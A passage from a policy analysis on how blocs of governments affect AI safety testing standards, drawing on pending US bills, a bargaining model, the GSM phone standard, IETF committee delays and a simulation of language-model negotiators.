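The bills would also change how useful SAFA is. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to check models, and somebody would have to decide which ones are competent. SAFA's auditor standards could become the starting point, which would reward its founders for staying together. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would do the testing itself, so a private accreditation scheme would matter much less.

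It is far from clear that any of them will pass. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in frontier safety but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. In early December, only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties.

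That bill would also let CAISI require developers to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. Companies that complied would face no antitrust risk (see the last row of the table of pauses). A developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down therefore has good reason to prefer the bill to a private agreement, although most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

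## How blocs change the standards that result

The SAFE AI Act would set stricter rules than the White House accord, but most of its measures would not apply for 18 months, while the accord's first deadline falls three months after signing. A bloc can likewise improve one feature of a standard and make another worse, so it helps to measure each feature separately.

| Outcome | What to record for a standard on testing AI models |
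|---|---|
| Strictness | Which models need tests, who runs them, and what follows a failure |
| Speed | Time from the first proposal to an agreed text, and from there to the first tests |
| Adoption | The share of frontier models that developers actually test this way |
| Rival standards | How many different tests a developer must pass to sell in the main markets |

A standard's adoption depends on how many developers follow it and how many frontier models they build, not on how many governments support the text. A standard that two governments enforce on the companies that build most frontier models has wider adoption than one that 50 governments sign and no developer follows.

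### Working out what a bloc changed

A standard may be strict for reasons unrelated to the bloc that supported it. Successive drafts show which clauses changed and when, and stated positions show who asked for the changes. Even together, they may not establish the cause. For example, the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice made discrimination an optional risk, which Google and Microsoft had requested, but the change also had a legal justification. Drafts can also hide a bloc's influence, because a project leader who expects opposition may write the bloc's demands into the first version.

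The best way to estimate a bloc's effect on a standard is to compare the talks with similar ones that had no bloc. Suppose a draft's strictness rises from 3 to 6 in talks with a bloc, and from 3 to 5 in talks without one. The bloc then accounts for about one point of the three-point increase. Even that may overstate the bloc's effect, since blocs tend to form among governments that already agree.

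Counting signatures is easier, but the count partly reflects how little a text requires of its signatories, as the New Delhi declaration's long list of supporters suggests. A government's signature also does not show that any developer has changed its tests.

### Five members and one standard

Suppose five states want a standard at strictness levels 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and there is currently no standard, which counts as 0. Each state dislikes a text that is too strict as much as one that is too lenient by the same amount. Each will therefore accept anything up to twice the level it wants. The state that wants 2, for example, will accept anything up to 4, because 4 and 0 are equally far from 2.

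| How the group decides | Result | States covered |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | Between 2 and 4 | 5 |
| Majority vote, with amendments allowed | 5 | 5 |
| The state that wants 2 leaves, and the other four must agree | Between 4 and 8 | 4 |

Majority rule gives 5 because three states prefer it to anything lower and three prefer it to anything higher. This works only if the states that lose the vote have to obey the result, as they do in the EU.

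When all five states must agree, the four more ambitious ones can still gain by forming a bloc. Without one, they might settle for a standard of 2, which they all prefer to no standard. If they agree beforehand to reject anything below 4, they can get 4. Keeping to this threat takes some discipline, because each state would have to reject a standard it prefers to the status quo.

The states can't agree on a standard above level 4 without a side payment. At level 5, the least ambitious state would be three points from the level it wants, compared with two if there were no standard, so it would need a payment worth 1. The three states that want level 5 or higher would each gain 1 from the move from 4 to 5, so together they could easily cover the payment.

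The result also depends on who writes the text. If the state that wants 9 writes the draft and the others can only vote yes or no, a simple majority will pass a limit of 9, because the state that wants 5 is closer to 9 than to 0. If the draft needs four of the five votes, two states can block it, and the limit falls to 8.

Leaving out the least ambitious state doubles the standard's strictness from 4 to 8, but the standard no longer covers that state. If half of all frontier developers are based there, the choice is between a standard of 4 for all developers and a standard of 8 for half of them. Multiplying strictness by coverage gives 4 either way. This measure is crude, because a single untested model could do most of the harm. But it shows why a strict agreement without the United States would achieve much less unless its members also applied the rules to American models sold in their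 markets.

### Europe's mobile phone standard

The digital mobile phone standard GSM is one of the clearest successes for a bloc. In the 1980s, most Western European countries had their own analogue phone systems, which often didn't work across borders. In 1982, the association of European postal and telecommunications administrations set up a working party to design a common digital system. European law then required member states to reserve radio frequencies for that system (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003, *Standards in wireless telephone networks*).

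In 1987, ministers from France, Germany, Italy and the UK signed a declaration in Bonn supporting GSM and calling for a wider agreement, according to the Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*. That September, network operators from 13 countries agreed to deploy GSM on the same frequencies. The operators gave up the freedom to choose another system, so they were much closer to a bloc than the signatories of the AI declarations are.

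Europe had more than a million GSM users by the end of 1993. The United States let operators choose their own technology and ended up with four digital standards. The US regulator didn't finish the first auction of frequencies for the new digital services until March 1995, by which time every European country had at least one GSM operator.

The comparison favours Europe on adoption and on the number of rival standards, but the bloc may not explain the whole difference. American regulators released the frequencies later, which would have delayed digital services under any standard. The United States also had a common analogue system already, so it had less to gain from a new common one.

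Studies of many countries provide better evidence. *Entry, standards and competition* finds that standardisation sped up the launch and spread of second-generation phones, the generation that included GSM. Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, find a similar and considerable effect for earlier analogue phones. Pelkmans, in *The GSM standard*, credits GSM's adoption to coordination among governments, companies and European institutions. Together, these studies make a good case that a common standard helped mobile phones spread, though a common standard doesn't always need a bloc.

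The European approach also had drawbacks. *Entry, standards and competition* finds that operators competed less aggressively on price when they used the same standard. CDMA, the rival standard that the American company Qualcomm favoured, offered better data services and succeeded despite GSM's lead. The European standards institute that completed GSM weighted votes by companies' turnover in Europe, which gave European manufacturers an advantage.

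For the next generation of phones, Europe backed a technology called WCDMA. Gandal and colleagues report that it had only 160,000 subscribers worldwide by the end of January 2003, compared with almost 32 million for its main rival. WCDMA later overtook that rival despite this slow start, but if Europe had chosen badly, all of its members would have made the same mistake.

GSM is a better guide to agreeing on a method for testing AI safety than to making developers run expensive tests. A phone company has little reason to depart from the GSM standard, because its phones would not work on other networks. An AI developer that skips a safety test, however, saves money and can still sell its model.

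### How commercial conflict slows a committee

The GSM mobile phone standard took 11 years to go from a working party to a million users. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measures one cause of such delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The study covers 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. A draft needs "rough consensus" in its working group, which means support from well over half of the active participants, but not necessarily all.

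During those years, the IETF changed from a mostly academic body into one where companies had a lot of money at stake. Simcoe measured this change with the "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of email addresses on each group's mailing list that came from commercial domains.

Commercial groups might also be slower because they work on harder problems. To separate this cause from conflict, Simcoe compared the IETF's official standards with its other documents, which only share information or describe experiments. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that the IETF doesn't endorse. If hard problems or slow reviewers caused the delay, both kinds should take longer in commercial groups, but if conflict caused it, only the standards should.

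Standards took 774 days on average, compared with 595 for the other documents. The gap grew by 7.8 days for each percentage point rise in commercial participation. Participation rose by about 30 points in the 1990s, which would have widened the gap by about 234 days, or nearly eight months. Other versions of the analysis put the effect at between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point, so its exact size is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear.

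In Simcoe's explanation, companies each have their own design and keep improving it. A company that is about to lose can hold out in the hope that its next version will win. Some waiting is useful because the designs get better, but it lasts too long when winning is worth a lot to one company and that company can't easily compensate the others. Consistent with this, standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer, perhaps because these authors had less to trade. That result was weaker when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group.

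The study measures conflict between companies but doesn't compare committees with and without blocs. A bloc could shorten the talks by settling its members' disputes beforehand and letting them trade concessions across several standards. It could also lengthen them if its members had invested so much in their common design that they refused to compromise. The study also doesn't show that slower standards were worse, since some of the extra time may have improved them.

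### Tests that expire

Eight months is a long delay for an AI test, because models can improve enough in that time to make the test too easy. In the evaluation network's pilot, for example, Llama 3.1 already answered nearly all the school mathematics questions correctly. A test that easy is of little use for comparing two strong models. Tests also become less useful when developers train models on the answers, accidentally or deliberately.

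Suppose a test stays useful for 18 months after its design. If governments take six months to agree on it, they can use it for a year. If commercial conflict adds eight months, they can use it for only four months. If they take more than two years, as the average IETF standard did, the test will be useless before they adopt it.

A testing standard's rules on how many attempts a model gets, which records evaluators keep and how they check an automated judge should still make sense when the test questions change. A bloc could therefore negotiate those rules slowly and let a technical group replace the questions without a new vote. Similarly, the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law.

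This arrangement moves some of the conflict to the technical group. A government that wants lenient rules could try to appoint experts who prefer easy questions, which could weaken the standard without any change to its text. Members would need to agree on how to choose the experts. They should also require the experts to compare each new test with the old one on the same models before replacing the old test.

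### Coalitions of language models

Researchers can't rerun a real negotiation without its blocs, but they can simulate one. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play 13 participants affected by the US chip export controls of October 2022. The participants included the American and Chinese governments, chip companies and AI developers on both sides, TSMC, the EU and India. The researchers gave each agent a description, based on its participant's public record, that listed its goals and the concessions it would refuse to make.

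Each agent first said what it would do alone. It then proposed joint actions to named partners, which could accept, reject or make a counter-offer. An accepted proposal counted as a committed coalition. Over six rounds, the agents formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese participant. The agents mostly planned two rival supply chains. For example, one side proposed a chip factory in Arizona that would exclude China, and the other proposed a $50 billion Chinese national chip fund.

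The researchers then ran a version in which each agent had to include a rival as a partner. This time, 37 of 72 coalitions crossed the US-China line. The agents agreed on measures such as creating a mutually verified category of less powerful chips and trading computing power for safety commitments, but they didn't trade access to the most advanced chips.

Le and colleagues call the contrast "a property of the instruction rather than an emergent finding". The second group of agents crossed bloc lines because the researchers had told them to, so the increase from 0 to 37 shows that the models could write plausible cross-bloc deals when the task required them, not that the agents discovered a shared interest or changed their minds. In an appendix, the researchers go further and say the agents "simply prefer not to" cross bloc lines on their own. That description is doubtful, because a model's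 default output could have several causes.

One possible cause is that the models' training data already covered what had happened. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, whose training data extends to about 2024, long after the export controls. The descriptions also drew on forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a scenario about an AI race between the United States and China. One would expect models with that background to produce two opposing blocs.

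Another problem is that the public record contains more speeches, lobbying and official decisions than private bargaining, where governments often make their least popular compromises. The 77 coalitions also came from the same 13 agents, so they are much weaker evidence than 77 separate negotiations would be.

Chip controls also differ from safety standards because a government loses some of its advantage when a rival gets better chips, but may benefit when a rival tests its models properly. The experiment would be more informative if researchers repeated it with a testing standard, varied the wording of the instructions and compared the agents' deals with talks held after the models' training ended. For now, it can generate possible deals but provides little evidence of which ones governments would accept.

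### Do exclusive groups divide the world?

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) warns that AI governance is becoming fragmented and that export controls leave less room for cooperation. It calls for a system centred on the UN, which is also China's official position. Most of its contributors work at Chinese institutions, although one of its two leaders is at the University of Cambridge. The argument still deserves an answer, because a group that excludes China leaves out one of the two countries that build most of the leading models.

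A common argument for blocs is that a small group can write a text quickly and others can adopt it later. GSM, the mobile phone standard, supports this fairly well. It began with a small group of European countries and by 2003 was the most widespread telecoms standard in the world, according to *Overcoming a Technological Discontinuity* (Palmberg and Martikainen, 2003). In AI, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles in May 2019. A month later, the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. Those principles were broad and voluntary, though, so endorsing them committed governments to very little.

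Whether a bloc causes fragmentation depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose ten markets would otherwise each have their own test. If they form two blocs of five, a developer has to pass two tests instead of ten, so the blocs reduce fragmentation. But if all ten were about to agree on one test, the same blocs increase it. Global agreement on demanding tests doesn't look close, given American opposition to global governance of AI, so the realistic alternative to blocs for strict standards is probably separate national rules.

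Blocs can still make a later agreement harder. In the earlier example of two rival tests, a leading power with a large enough home market did better by keeping its own test than by switching. Two large blocs could both be in that position. Their companies would have built products around different tests, and their officials' careers would be tied to those tests. It might therefore be fairly easy to get from ten tests down to two, but much harder to agree on a single one.

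A small group's standard is more likely to spread if outsiders can use it without joining and gain something by doing so. Foreign operators, for example, could buy GSM equipment that large European sales had made cheaper. Anyone can already read and follow the evaluation network's guidance. Outsiders would gain from using it if governments or large customers accepted results from any competent evaluator who followed it, including a Chinese one.

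A bloc that opens its test methods to everyone would need some other members-only benefit to keep its members, such as early access to new models for governments that enforce the tests.
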